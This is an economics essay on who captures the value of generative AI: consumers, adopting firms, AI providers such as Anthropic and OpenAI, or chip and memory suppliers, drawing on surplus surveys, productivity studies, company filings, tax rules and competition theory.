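Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their $500 cap conservative because some people value AI at more than that. This is true if the people who refused $500 meant their answers, but someone who dislikes the idea of being paid to change a habit, or who does not take the question seriously, may refuse $500 as readily as $5. The fitted curve also overestimates refusals at $500, predicting about 17% of users when only 12% refused.

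A difference in caps may explain much of the rise in the mean. *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, a set of slides by Collis, lists the share of users who would keep AI when offered each of seven sums from $1 to $400. The area under straight lines joining those points is $98, the same as the published mean for 2025. The 2025 figure therefore appears to stop at $400, although the offers listed in the paper run up to $500. Stopping the 2026 curve at $400 too would lower its mean to about $106. The average value per user would then have risen by less than 10% between the surveys, instead of 27%, and most of the growth in the total would have come from new users. The rise in the median does not depend on the cap, so the typical user probably did come to value AI more.

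### What people would accept and what they would pay

V is the most a buyer would pay, but people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, partly because they dislike losses and partly because their income limits what they can pay but not what they can ask for. stevenc81 cites a 2002 review by John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell, in which people demanded on average about seven times what they would pay. Dividing $124.50 by seven gives about $18 a month, or $25 billion a year. This adjustment is rough because the ratio averages many different goods and may not hold for chatbots.

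Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that willingness to accept is the correct measure for something people already have. That is reasonable for measuring how much worse off users would be without AI. But providers cannot charge more than users are willing to pay, and a tax that raises the price is subject to the same limit. The $172 billion is therefore a poor guide to how much providers or governments could collect from these users.

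Nobody in the surveys lost access or received the money, so people may have answered carelessly. Earlier research on Facebook suggests that this could make the estimate too low. The blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers carried out the choice of one participant in 200 and checked that those who took the money stayed off Facebook for a month. According to Collis, people valued Facebook 3.5 times as highly when the choice was real as when it was hypothetical, though the same may not be true of chatbots.

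stevenc81 also points to what people do. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and only 50 million of them paid. If AI is worth $124.50 a month to the average user, he asks, why do 94% decline to pay $20? One answer is that they can use the free version. Declining to pay shows only that the better version is not worth an extra $20 to them. His figures are also for the whole world, while the surveys covered Americans. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 US users and found that 25% of ChatGPT's users paid for their own subscription and another 7% had one through work or school. Zou also recruited through Prolific, whose members may be keener on technology than other people. Still, a sizeable minority of subscribers is what one would expect when a minority of users values AI very highly.

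The sums people ask for in the survey already allow for Google Search and Wikipedia, because people know they could still use them without chatbots. stevenc81's proposal to roughly halve the estimate because of these alternatives would therefore count them twice. The survey's offer does require people to give up every chatbot, so they cannot switch to another one. A woman who would want $100 to go without AI might give up ChatGPT alone for $2, because Gemini would do nearly as well. The people surveyed in 2026 used 2.6 AI products each on average, and Zou found that 43% of users relied on different assistants for different tasks. The surplus from AI as a whole can therefore be very large even when no single provider could charge much for its own model.

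A provider can also take some of the surplus without charging users, by showing them ads. In an experiment where people chose between hypothetical subscription plans, Zou estimated that users would pay $6.46 a month to avoid answers containing sponsored content. That is more than half of the median value of AI in the Stanford survey. The two methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but advertising could cancel out a large part of what a typical free user gains.

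### Gains at work and gains at others' expense

Almost half of the people surveyed in 2026 used AI for their jobs, and the median value they placed on it was about $9 a month higher than that of similar people who did not use it for work. Suppose an analyst uses AI to finish in six hours a report that used to take eight, and would want $200 a month to go back to working without it. She keeps the gain if she goes home early, but her employer receives much of it if he gives her another report to write. In that case, counting both her $200 as consumer surplus and the extra report as business output would count part of the gain twice.

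People value AI partly because they do not want to fall behind others who use it. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription that their teenage child could use for schoolwork. The average rose by about $11, or more than 60%, when the share of other children using AI went from 20% to 80%, according to *AI for homework* (2026), a summary of the published study by the research centre ECONtribute. Follow-up experiments suggested that social pressure caused the increase, since hearing about other children's use did little to change what parents thought of the AI's quality.

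The Stanford question has the same weakness, because it is about one person giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. Suppose a student wants $50 a month to give up AI, mainly because classmates who kept it would get better marks than her. If the whole class gave it up, each student would lose much less than $50 a month, so adding up such answers overstates the gain to society. But embarrassment can make answers too low. *Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta, 2026) finds that people understate their interest in uses that carry a stigma, such as romantic companions.

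### Why the 2024 ratio is out of date

The best-known comparison in this debate is still between 2024's $97 billion of consumer surplus and $7 billion of revenue. Collis calculates the surplus by multiplying 82.3 million users by $98 a month over twelve months, and concludes that about 93% of the gains went to consumers.

The comparison is shaky even for 2024. The 2026 paper dates the $98 to July 2025 and mentions a small survey of 502 people in December 2024 with a median of only $0.52. The $97 billion appears to combine the number of users in 2024 with what users said in 2025, when they may have valued AI more. In addition, the $7 billion is revenue, and using the providers' profit instead would raise the consumers' share above 93%.

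The ratio is certainly wrong for 2026, because revenue has grown many times over. stevenc81 reports that Anthropic's revenue alone had passed a rate of $30 billion a year by April 2026. He counts $49 billion of US spending on AI in 2025, $37 billion by businesses and $12 billion by consumers. He argues that AI companies now take in more than consumers gain.

His argument compares businesses' payments with households' benefits, but leaves out what businesses got for their money. For households alone, the 2025 figures are $116 billion of surplus and $12 billion of spending, or about ten to one. Dividing the surplus by seven, as he suggests, leaves about $17 billion. That is still more than households spent, and providers have to cover their costs out of that spending. Premise 1 therefore holds for households even after a severe correction, although the margin may be far smaller than the famous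 ratio suggests.

A large surplus is also normal for a free online service. Collis estimates that ten other digital goods are worth $1.29 trillion a year to Americans, several times his colleagues' highest figure for AI. *Sex, Drugs and Economics* points out that comparing such sums with gross domestic product can mislead, because every product is worth more than its price to some buyers, and GDP leaves out that extra value for all products.

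### How much adopting firms gain

Most research on AI at work measures how fast people do particular tasks. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of this research by the economist Imas, includes a study in which customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more issues an hour. In three trials with nearly 5,000 software developers, those with an AI tool completed 26% more tasks.

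Gains for whole firms look much smaller. Salomé Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives about 2025. According to Imas, their answers implied that AI raised revenue per worker by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services, and by about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives expected the effect to roughly double in 2026. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries, and over 80% said AI had made no difference to productivity or employment in the past three years. Both results could be true if a minority of firms gained a lot and most gained nothing.

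Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues found a larger effect in a study of more than 12,000 European and American firms. Adopting AI raised output per worker by 4%, with no significant effect in small firms, according to Rinehart's (2026) testimony to the US Senate, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*. Firms gained more if they also spent more on software and training. Firms that chose to use AI may have been better run to begin with, so the researchers predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms.

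US GDP was about $29.3 trillion in 2024, so a gain of 0.4% to 0.8% across the whole economy would be worth $117 billion to $234 billion a year. That is comparable to the total for households and three to six times the $37 billion that businesses spent on AI in 2025. This estimate is rough because it relies on executives' impressions and applies them to parts of the economy that Baslandze and colleagues did not survey. On these figures, AI bills could take a larger share of the gain than in the insurer's case, where the provider charged a tenth of the saving.

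National statistics may be starting to show an effect from AI. Brynjolfsson calculated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, almost double the average of the past decade. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* cautions that the data are noisy, that spending on data centres may explain some of the growth, and that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm. Most firm-level studies use data from 2025 or earlier, before the far more capable AI agents of 2026. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) explains that general-purpose technologies usually produce measurable productivity gains only after firms have adopted them and invested widely. Current gains are therefore probably larger than the firm-level studies found.

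### Who ends up with the firms' gains

Few studies directly measure the profits of firms that adopt AI, and those measurements miss any savings that firms pass on to customers or staff. In a trial that Imas describes, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small businesses in Kenya access to an AI adviser for five months, and found no average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15%, while weak ones did 8% to 10% worse. The adviser used GPT-4, a 2023 model that is far behind current ones. In e-commerce experiments run in 2023 and 2024, customer-service chatbots raised sales by 16%, though some of the extra sales may have come at the expense of other shops.

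Investors expected firms that adopted AI to keep some of the value it creates. Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues found that in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares of companies whose workers did many tasks that AI could help with outperformed those of the least exposed companies by 5%. Investors were forecasting profits before anyone knew how quickly rivals would adopt the same tools. If Nordhaus's estimates are a guide, firms will lose most of any advantage as their rivals catch up.

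Evidence on pay is mixed. Aldasoro and colleagues found that workers at European firms that adopted AI received higher wages. Rinehart adds that the 4% gain came from more capital per worker, not from job cuts, so part of it had to pay for extra equipment and software rather than wages or profits. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official pay records. Chatbots saved users an average of 2.8% of their time, but two years after ChatGPT's launch there was no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and the data ruled out effects above 2%. Earnings grew faster for workers who moved to another occupation, but too few did so to change the average.

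The Danish results don't show what happened to the time saved. Employers may have received more work for the same pay, or staff may have worked at a less hurried pace. In the second case, AI would have made staff better off, but the gain would not appear in payroll records.

AI has probably left some workers worse off. In a 2025 study that Imas summarises, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a relative fall of 15% to 16% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, while experienced workers' employment was comparatively stable. The wages missed by people who cannot find a first job must be set against the gains to firms and their customers. It is uncertain how much of the fall AI caused, because Morgan Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

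Customers are the hardest group to study because none of these studies of firms measures the prices they charge. Price cuts would also keep the gain from showing up in revenue. Suppose an accounting firm completes 100 tax returns a week at $200 each, and AI lets the same staff complete 110. If competition pushes the price down to $182, weekly revenue stays at about $20,000. Revenue per worker has not changed, although the staff complete 10% more returns and each customer saves $18. This could help explain why the executives in Baslandze's survey believed AI had raised productivity by more than their revenue figures implied. The usual explanation, which Imas also gives, is that extra output takes time to appear.

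Customers can also gain from better quality or more choice. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support for breast screening cut scan readings by 44% and raised the number of cancers found by 29%. The health service saved doctors' time and patients got earlier diagnoses, without any change in price. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that the number of new book titles tripled between 2022 and 2025 and their average quality fell, but readers could ignore the bad ones and choose from more good ones. They estimate that the wider choice could eventually raise readers' consumer surplus by 25% to 50%.

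## What AI providers and their suppliers earn now

Customers pay AI providers tens of billions of dollars a year, but Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest companies whose main business is selling AI models, still spend more than they take in. Their largest expense is computing, which they buy from cloud companies. The cloud companies use that money to buy chips, and the makers of chips and memory earn very high profits.

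Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides the most detailed figures, because US law required it to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share prospectus it filed on 2 November, updates them to the end of September.

### How Anthropic spends its revenue

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). It then took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Most of this came from customers who pay per token, and a smaller part from subscriptions. The operating result below is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and changes in the value of financial contracts.

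| 2026 (unaudited) | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.73 billion | −$1.67 billion |
| April to June | $11.56 billion | +$0.97 billion |
| July to September | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion |
| Nine months | $33.24 billion | −$1.26 billion |

MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that the second quarter was Anthropic's only profitable one of the past seven, and that computing and infrastructure made up more than half of its expenses over the nine months.

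*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports Anthropic's main costs for the first half of the year. For every $100 that customers paid, Anthropic spent $55 on computing, about $19 on staff, another $19 on sales, marketing and partnerships, and roughly $11 on everything else, so it lost about $4.

Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in early 2025, but only 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. This improvement paused in the third quarter, when the company made an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's two main reasons: $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity.

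The $5.0 billion is the total cost of the short-term computing, not just the extra cost of renting it late. Anthropic says long-term contracts are significantly cheaper but doesn't say by how much. If it had paid 25% less under long-term contracts, it would have saved $1.25 billion and turned the quarter's loss into a profit of nearly $700 million.

Anthropic also publishes an adjusted margin, which fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It excludes the donations and the cost of paying staff in shares. Excluding the donations is reasonable for judging whether selling AI is profitable. But the shares are a cost of doing business, because without them Anthropic would have to pay higher salaries to employ people who could work elsewhere. Excluding only the donations gives a third-quarter profit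 of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

### The $104 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, more than three times its revenue. It spent far less than $104 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by the end of June the company had raised $141 billion in total and still held $131 billion.

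The loss comes mainly from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through notes that convert into $1 billion worth of shares at today's price. If the share price triples, the notes are worth $3 billion, and the company must record that it owes that amount. Its accounts then show a $2 billion loss, although no cash has left the business. The noteholder will get shares cheaply at the other shareholders' expense, but the shares those shareholders already own have also tripled in value. Under this rule, the company's reported loss grows as its share price rises.

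In the first half of 2026, changes in the value of these notes and similar contracts came to $72.4 billion, and Franzen identifies another $8.7 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments. Together they account for practically all of the half-year's $80.7 billion net loss. The third quarter added $23.3 billion, again mostly from the notes. The same thing happened in 2025, when $34 billion of a $42 billion loss was an accounting charge (Dina 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). US tax law generally doesn't let a company deduct increases in the value of its own convertible notes, so Anthropic probably cannot deduct most of the $104 billion from future profits.

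Anthropic's operating loss of $1.26 billion is a better measure of what it earned from selling AI than its cash flow. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable because its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half. But that figure leaves out the $2.2 billion in shares that Anthropic paid its staff, and Anthropic attributes part of the inflow to when customers paid and when its own bills fell due.

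### Computing that Anthropic has already ordered

Anthropic has also signed contracts to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. It will record the cost of computing as an expense only as it uses it. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, which is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. It must pay a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045.

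After the first year, payments up to 2030 average about $116 billion a year. If computing continued to take half of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $230 billion a year, more than three times its current rate. This estimate is rough because some of the money will buy equipment that lasts for years. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) also concludes that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

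Anthropic may have to pay for computing that it does not use, but its customers have made no matching commitment. Pay-as-you-go sales supplied 80% of first-half revenue, and many of those customers can leave at any time. A slowdown in demand could therefore quickly produce large operating losses.

Google and Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips, account for nearly a third of the commitments (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX each have deals worth more than $100 billion.

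Some of these suppliers earn money from Anthropic in several ways. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for their cloud customers. If a bank buys Claude through Amazon, for example, Amazon passes money to Anthropic, which then pays Amazon for computing. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic. In one quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded more income from its stake than from its entire advertising business. That income came from the same rise in valuation that produced Anthropic's paper loss, and Amazon normally owes no tax on it until it sells the shares.

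### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has not published its accounts, but reporters obtained its audited figures for 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's computing and owns part of the company. That was more than OpenAI received from all its customers, and investors covered the loss.

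OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly since then, but its losses in dollars have not shrunk. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, compared with a loss of $10.1 billion in the second quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Including $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, it lost about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue.

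Free users probably explain part of the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and each question they ask uses computing. OpenAI began showing them ads in February, and by August it expected about $1 billion a year from the ads (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). That would cover less than ten days of OpenAI's spending at the third-quarter rate.

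Google and Microsoft are very profitable, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the profit comes from AI. Google's cloud division made an operating profit of $13.9 billion on revenue of $58.7 billion in 2025, a margin of 24%. This is not the margin on selling Gemini, Google's main model, because the revenue includes ordinary data storage and Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports the cost of developing its general AI models separately. The division's revenue also leaves out what AI adds to Google's search advertising. Microsoft has sometimes announced the yearly sales rate of its AI business, such as $13 billion in January 2025, without giving its costs.

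A tax on AI providers' profits is hard to define when the providers also run other businesses. Google, for example, could report a small profit on its models and a large one on advertising or cloud services by choosing how to divide shared costs among them.

### High margins on chips and memory

Chip and memory suppliers have the highest margins. The table shows each company's latest full financial year, except for Anthropic, whose figures cover nine months of 2026. SK Hynix, a South Korean company, is a leading maker of the fast memory that sits beside AI chips.

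| Company | Revenue | Operating profit | Margin | Where it books most of its profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13.1 billion | −$20.9 billion | −160% | No profit yet (US company) |
| Anthropic | $33.2 billion | −$1.3 billion | −4% | No profit yet (US company) |
| Google's cloud division | $58.7 billion | $13.9 billion | 24% | United States |
| Nvidia | $216 billion | $130 billion | 60% | United States |
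| TSMC | $122 billion | $62 billion | 51% | Taiwan |
| SK Hynix | about $68 billion | about $33 billion | 49% | South Korea |

Nvidia earns about nine-tenths of its revenue from data centres, so most of its profit depends on AI. TSMC depends less on AI because it also makes chips for phones and many other products. It estimated that AI processors made up less than a fifth of its sales in 2025.

Adding these revenues together would count the same money more than once. When Nvidia sells a chip for $30,000, part of that pays TSMC for making the chip and part pays for memory.

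Payments from AI users are too small to explain the suppliers' profits. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in under $18 billion in 2025, less than a tenth of Nvidia's sales in almost the same period. Cloud companies bought most of the chips with profits from their other businesses and with borrowed money, hoping that AI revenue would come later.

Accounting rules widen the gap in timing. Suppose a cloud company buys $60 million of Nvidia chips. At a 60% margin, Nvidia immediately records a profit of $36 million. The buyer spreads the cost over the chips' expected life, often about six years, so it records an expense of only $10 million in the first year. If the chips last three years, the longest that Kshirsagar expects, the true cost is $20 million a year and the cloud company is overstating its profit.

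The suppliers' profits could also fall sharply if cloud companies cut their orders. In 2023, when there was too much memory on the market, SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won, about $6 billion. A government that relied on taxing memory makers would have collected very little that year, although Garicano and Saa-Requejo are right that suppliers have more pricing power than providers today.

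### Why taxable profit is smaller still

A company's taxable profit differs from the profit in its accounts. The US federal corporate tax rate is 21%, but several rules reduce or postpone what companies owe.

A law that Congress passed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the whole cost of most new equipment in the year they start using it, whereas in their accounts they spread the cost over the equipment's life. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on servers that last six years and bring in $5 billion a year after other costs, and it has no other business.

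| Year | Profit in the accounts | Taxable profit | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.33 billion | none (loss of $5 billion) | none |
| 2 | $3.33 billion | $1 billion | $0.21 billion |
| 3 | $3.33 billion | $4 billion | $0.84 billion |
| 4, 5 and 6 (each) | $3.33 billion | $5 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Total | $20 billion | $20 billion | $4.2 billion |

The company uses the first year's loss to reduce later taxable profits. US companies can carry losses forward indefinitely, but a loss can cancel at most 80% of the taxable profit in any later year, so the company owes some tax in year 2. Over six years it pays the full 21%. But if it buys more servers every year, new deductions keep replacing the old ones, and it can put off much of the tax for as long as it grows.

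Delaying tax is worth money to a company, but the tax still raises revenue. Deducting the full cost of servers in the first year is roughly equivalent to the government paying 21% of that cost and taking 21% of what the servers earn. Investments that yield only the normal return then bear almost no tax in present value, and most of the revenue comes from economic rent. If the company also borrows to buy the servers and deducts the interest, the tax system can subsidise the purchase.

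Anthropic has rented most of its computing, so the owners of the equipment get the fast deduction and Anthropic deducts the rent. That will change as it builds its own data centres. By the third quarter its purchase commitments had reached about $314 billion, nearly six times the $55 billion that Deutscher gives for the end of 2025.

The 2025 law also lets companies immediately deduct the cost of research done in the United States. From 2022 to 2024, they had to spread the deduction over five years. AI providers benefit a great deal, because much of their spending on researchers and on training new models probably counts as research. A separate tax credit for research further reduces their taxes.

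Past losses will also affect future tax bills. Anthropic's operating losses since the start of 2025 total about $9 billion. Its losses under tax rules may be quite different, but if it carried $9 billion into a year with $10 billion of taxable profit, it could deduct $8 billion and pay $420 million in tax instead of $2.1 billion. It would have $1 billion of losses left for the following year.

Paying employees in shares may produce a larger deduction than any of these losses. Suppose Anthropic promised an engineer a share when it was worth $10, and she receives it when it is worth $83, the price in the company's November share sale according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The accounts record a cost of $10, but the company can usually deduct the full $83 from its taxable profit, which saves it about $17 in tax. The engineer owes income tax on the $83,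 up to about $31 at the top federal rate. The government therefore collects more than it gives up, although a list of corporate tax payments would show only the company's saving.

These rules can matter a lot even for the largest, highly profitable technology companies. For 2025, Amazon owed about $1.2 billion of current federal income tax on roughly $90 billion of US profit, and Meta owed about $2.8 billion on $79 billion. At the full 21% rate, they would have owed about $35 billion combined. They will pay some of the difference later if their investment slows.

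Nvidia pays more because it designs chips and leaves the expensive factories to TSMC, so it has less equipment to write off. In its financial year to January 2025, its income tax charge was $11.1 billion on a profit of $84 billion, or 13%. This was below the US federal rate of 21%, partly because of an American tax break for export income.

Congress has imposed a 15% minimum tax on the profits that companies report to shareholders, if those profits average more than $1 billion a year. But these companies can still use the fast deduction for equipment to reduce the tax.

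### Profits once investment slows

Selling AI can be a good business even if profits are low today, because a growing provider uses the revenue from its current model to pay for the next one, which usually costs much more. In this simplified example, every model earns back twice what it cost to build, after the expense of running it for customers.

| Year | Earned by the current model | Spent on the next model | Profit |
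|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $4 billion | −$2 billion |
| 3 | $8 billion | $8 billion | none |
| 4 | $16 billion | none | $16 billion |

A profit tax would raise nothing in the company's first three years and about $2.7 billion in year 4, after the company deducted its earlier losses. Someone who looked only at the first three years would conclude that the company could not make money.

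The $16 billion depends on the company keeping its customers for a year after it stops building models. If a rival would otherwise take them with a better model, the company has to spend another $16 billion in year 4 and again makes nothing. Training new models is then a permanent running cost, like restocking a shop. The accounts through year 3 look the same in both cases. Investors who valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in November are betting that its profits will eventually be large.

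A slowdown would hurt suppliers first. Nvidia would lose sales as soon as cloud companies stopped adding data centres, and for several more years those companies would still be recording the cost of chips they had already bought. Providers might then pay less for computing and earn more, so taxable profit could move from Nvidia to the providers that now lose money.

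## Whether AI providers' share will stay small

AI providers may one day spend less on new models, but they will keep the savings only if competition doesn't force them to cut prices. According to Premise 2, competition will force those cuts. The economists who defend the premise start from an old economic model of price competition. Many critics of the premise accept that reasoning for the sale of plain access to an AI model, but they expect providers to start selling something else or to end up with fewer rivals.

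### Undercutting down to cost

Suppose two providers sell equally good models. Each spends $4 on computing to produce a million tokens, and customers would pay up to $50. If one charges $20, the other can charge $19 and take every customer, so the first cuts its price to $18. The undercutting stops at $4, because below that each sale loses money. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Even with only two providers, customers keep $46 of value on every million tokens and the providers make no profit.

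A provider with an advantage over its rivals can earn more. If its cost is $4 and its rival's is $6, it can charge just under $6 and earn almost $2. If both have costs of $4 but customers get $10 more value from its model, it can charge nearly $14 and earn almost $10. But its profit on each sale can't exceed its advantage over the next-best seller, however much AI is worth to the customer.

Narayanan and Kapur think the sale of model access comes unusually close to this textbook case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier with models that perform similarly, and customers can compare them on hundreds of public tests. New methods spread quickly between the companies, so their costs are similar too. Each can serve customers almost anywhere, whereas a railway often had no competitor in its area. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, had already called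 competition close to Bertrand's model, because observers reported that prices barely covered the cost of running the AI systems. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that the industry will come to resemble the electricity grid, with several suppliers, near-commodity prices and most of the value going to users.

Narayanan and Kapur also doubt that providers could make up for thin margins by selling more. They estimate that recovering $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment within five years, at a net margin of 5%, would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year. The higher figure is about a quarter of world GDP. These estimates are too high because companies deduct the cost of equipment before calculating net profit, so the calculation counts that cost twice. Investors would still need a return, but the revenue required is much lower.

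### Three theses about where the value goes

Garicano and Saa-Requejo base their case on three theses. The first is that competition among providers will stay intense because customers can switch easily. In May 2026 they found that MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model and the most used Chinese one, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25, almost 22 times as much. They argue that frontier providers cannot raise their prices much because many customers would move to cheaper models that are good enough.

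Customers must see some difference between the two models, or nobody would pay $25. Suppose a law firm uses 100,000 tokens to review a contract, which costs $2.50 with Claude and about 12 cents with MiniMax. If Claude's answer saves one minute of a lawyer's time at $200 an hour, it is worth $3.33 more to the firm, so Claude is the better buy. A shop that sorts a million customer emails, at 100 tokens each, would pay $2,500 with Claude and $115 with MiniMax, and might notice no difference in the results. The open-weight model therefore limits prices much more for routine work than for work where mistakes are expensive.

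Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that providers can make a profit, but they expect the race for better models to consume it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the cost of training frontier models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo's second thesis is that suppliers own the scarce input. In 2025, AI chips used 9% of the capacity of TSMC's N3 production line, one of its most advanced. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected 60% for 2026 and 90% for 2027. TSMC and Nvidia have rationed their output rather than charging as much as buyers would pay. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the two companies are holding prices down to help the market grow. If so, the companies could later raise prices and take more of whatever the AI providers earn.

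In the short run, however, the second thesis weakens the first. In Bertrand's model, sellers undercut each other because the cheaper one can serve every customer. A provider that is short of chips cannot take all of its rival's customers, so it has less reason to cut its price. SemiAnalysis expects the shortage to keep providers' gross margins high. Narayanan and Kapur reply that new data centres and more efficient software will relieve the shortage, making it temporary.

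The third thesis is that most organisations need better ways of working more than they need better models. A tax authority could use AI to flag suspected fraud, but it must still justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal. Garicano and Saa-Requejo also point to the $27 billion programme that the United States began in 2009 to digitise hospital records. More than a decade later, doctors spent about half their day on the records and a quarter with patients. If the best model adds little in most workplaces, its maker has only a small advantage over the next-best seller and earns only a small margin. Garicano and Saa-Requejo make an exception for coding, where better models have made a large difference. The thesis would also weaken if future models could do much of the reorganising themselves.

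Even if providers keep little of AI's value, the firms that adopt it may not keep much either. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one provider that sells to two competing firms, each of which adapts the model for its own customers. As computing gets cheaper, the provider's profit and the customers' surplus both rise, but the two firms' profits may fall because they compete harder over quality. This shows that implementing AI well does not guarantee profit when rivals do the same, though the analysis cannot be used to test premise 2 because it includes only one provider.

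### Complementary assets and the CT scanner

Inventors often lose their profits to companies that arrive later. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece argues that who profits depends on how easily rivals can copy the invention and who owns its complementary assets, the other things needed to profit from it, such as factories, sales staff and repair services. If these assets are ordinary, the inventor can hire them from many suppliers, as a running-shoe company can with general-purpose factories. But if rivals can copy the invention and only a few firms own the specialised assets it needs, those firms can take most, or conceivably all, of the profit.

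His main example is the CT scanner. Godfrey Hounsfield developed it at EMI, a British company better known for its records, and EMI brought it to the United States in 1973. The scanner was far more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training, support and servicing that EMI was not set up to provide. General Electric and another American company, Technicare, already sold and serviced medical equipment. They studied EMI's machine, improved on it and sold their versions through their existing businesses. By 1978 EMI had lost its lead. In 1979, the year Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize, another British company had to rescue EMI. General Electric later bought the scanner business.

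EMI had other problems besides a lack of service staff. In 1977 the US government began to require approval for purchases of expensive medical equipment, which shrank the market. Prospect's *Scanner in the works* also blames weak American patent protection and managers who spent their time on acquisitions such as the Blackpool Tower and a restaurant chain.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo explain EMI's failure differently, saying that it spent all its scanner revenue on trying to stay ahead. If the race to stay ahead ruined EMI, any AI provider could suffer the same fate, but if EMI failed because it lacked complementary assets, a provider with enough money can build or buy them. Anthropic has plenty of money, since its November share sale and a private placement brought in $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

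Teece's first test is how easily rivals can copy a product, and AI models are fairly easy to copy. Providers can keep their models' parameters secret, but rivals soon train models with similar abilities. His second test favours companies that already have customers. Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that businesses already pay for, so the AI appears to cost nothing extra. Premise 2 could therefore be true of Anthropic and OpenAI but false of Google.

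### Products that are hard to leave

Narayanan and Kapur agree that selling plain model access will leave little profit. They expect providers to avoid this by selling products built on the models. OpenAI already gets most of its revenue from ChatGPT rather than from selling access to software developers. Providers are also moving into business software and sending engineers to redesign their customers' work.

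The most ambitious of these products is the "digital worker", an AI agent that does a job within a team. Narayanan and Kapur think Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first from a major AI company. After two years at a haulage firm, for example, a digital worker would have learned which customers pay late and which manager has to approve a refund, and nobody would have written most of this down. Even an equally capable model from a rival would have to learn it all again. If disruption from switching would cost the firm $300,000, the provider can charge up to $300,000 more than its rival before the firm gains by leaving. The firm will also compare the price with a salary, which is usually far more than it spends on software.

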